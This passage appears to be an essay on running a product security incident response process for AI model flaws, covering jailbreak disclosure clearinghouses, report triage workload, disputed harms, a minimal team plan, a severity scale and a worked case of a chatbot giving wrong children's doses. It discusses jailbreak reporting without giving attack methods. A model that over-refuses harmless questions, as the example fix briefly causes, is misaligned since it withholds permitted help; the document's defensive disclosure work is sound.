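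The finder can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. This saves a lot of typing, but a dangerous jailbreak should go only to those who can help fix it, because each extra recipient could leak it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers at once and set a limited embargo. It would also pay finders from a fund the developers provide, and publish how long each developer takes to fix its flaws. An outside grader would have less reason than a developer to play down a jailbreak, though it would still depend on developers for money. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for sharing such information, but only among its members. Anthropic's new programme for cyber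 jailbreaks in Fable 5 is a simpler improvement. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement and report it to other affected companies.

### Objections to using a PSIRT for model flaws

Security staff know little about social harms. An analyst who can recognise memory corruption may not know whether a dose is safe for a two-year-old, or whether a chatbot's advice could make an eating disorder worse. But PSIRTs already rely on engineers who know the products better than they do, and an AI developer can keep a list of doctors, child safety experts and biologists to consult in the same way. The case manager only has to recognise which expert to call. Giving those experts enough authority is harder, because an engineer may be tempted to overrule a pharmacist when a launch is near.

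Reports could also overwhelm the team. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and one in 10,000 of them reports a bad answer each month. That makes 1,000 reports. Sorting them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or half of one employee's month. Trying to reproduce each one for four hours would take 4,000 hours, or a month's work for 25 full-time employees. The team therefore has time to look at every report but not to reproduce every one. It should group similar reports, test the groups that could cause the most harm first, and tell the other finders that their reports are on file. A larger developer would need software to sort the reports first and people to check a sample of what it rejects.

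The most difficult objection is that people disagree about what counts as harm. Some users would call a blunt answer about immigration offensive, while others would call a refusal censorship. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour, and that others may dispute theirs. A PSIRT has no special authority to make these choices. It can apply a published policy, explain its decision and record the disagreement, while executives are responsible for the policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert review disputed gradings of jailbreaks, and having senior managers sign any decision to overrule the expert. The same procedure could work for other flaws. Many reports won't need it because almost everyone agrees that the behaviour is harmful, as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine for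 a child.

### A minimal team for an AI developer

Suppose a company with 60 employees runs one chatbot and receives 100 reports a month. A full-time case manager handles the reports, and an engineer spends half of each week on tests. A lawyer and a press officer help when needed, and the company pays a pharmacist and a few other experts by the hour. The table adapts the 14 basic-level tasks in FIRST's checklist to this company.

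| Level 1 task | Adaptation |
|---|---|
| Executive sponsorship | The chief executive signs a mandate that covers model flaws and lets the team switch off a feature |
| List of stakeholders | Add outside experts, business customers and contacts at other AI developers |
| Budget | Include expert fees and the cost of thousands of test runs |
| Policies | Say which answers count as flaws, and promise not to sue people who test the model in good faith |
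| Intake of reports | Ask for the exact conversation, date, model and access route |
| Email address with an encryption key | Use one address for security and model flaws, with a warning about illegal images |
| Intake process | Acknowledge every report within three working days |
| Workflows for qualification and analysis | Send ordinary security flaws to engineers and other harms to the right expert |
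| Analysis of the options | Compare a filter, new instructions, retraining and withdrawal |
| Record of the fix | Record the flaw's rate before and after, and how many harmless requests the fix blocks |
| CVE and CVSS | Use them for security flaws, and the company's own scale for the rest |
| Templates | Add fields for dates, rates and whether the fix is partial |
| Notices to stakeholders | Tell affected users and business customers even if they have nothing to install |
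| Credit for finders | Offer it for model flaws too, without publishing dangerous prompts |

The basic level isn't quite enough for this company. FIRST leaves the ability to reproduce flaws until Level 2, but the company needs it from the first day because a few tries prove little about a model flaw. It also needs a simple version of the Level 3 coordination playbook, with one contact at each major developer and one at CERT/CC.

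For its own scale, the company could start with four levels.

| Severity | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could help someone kill many people, or is already causing serious injuries | Usable instructions for a biological weapon |
| High | Could seriously injure a person who trusts the answer | Wrong dose of a children's medicine |
| Medium | Could cause a loss that the person can recover from | Wrong deadline for a tax return |
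| Low | Causes annoyance or offence and little else | An insult in reply to a polite question |

The company can then move a flaw up or down the queue based on how often it occurs and how many people are likely to encounter it.

If the nurse reports the wrong dose to this company on a Monday, the case manager replies by Thursday. The engineer asks the chatbot the same question 500 times and gets ten wrong doses, which the pharmacist confirms could injure a child. The team rates the flaw High and adds an instruction that sends parents to the official dosing table. The next 1,500 runs produce no wrong dose, but the chatbot now refuses 40 of 1,000 harmless questions about medicines, up from ten before the change. The engineer narrows the instruction to children's doses and runs both tests again. The company then warns the parents it can identify and publishes a notice that credits the nurse.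 It also adds the question to the tests it runs before every update, because a later version of the model could make the same mistake.
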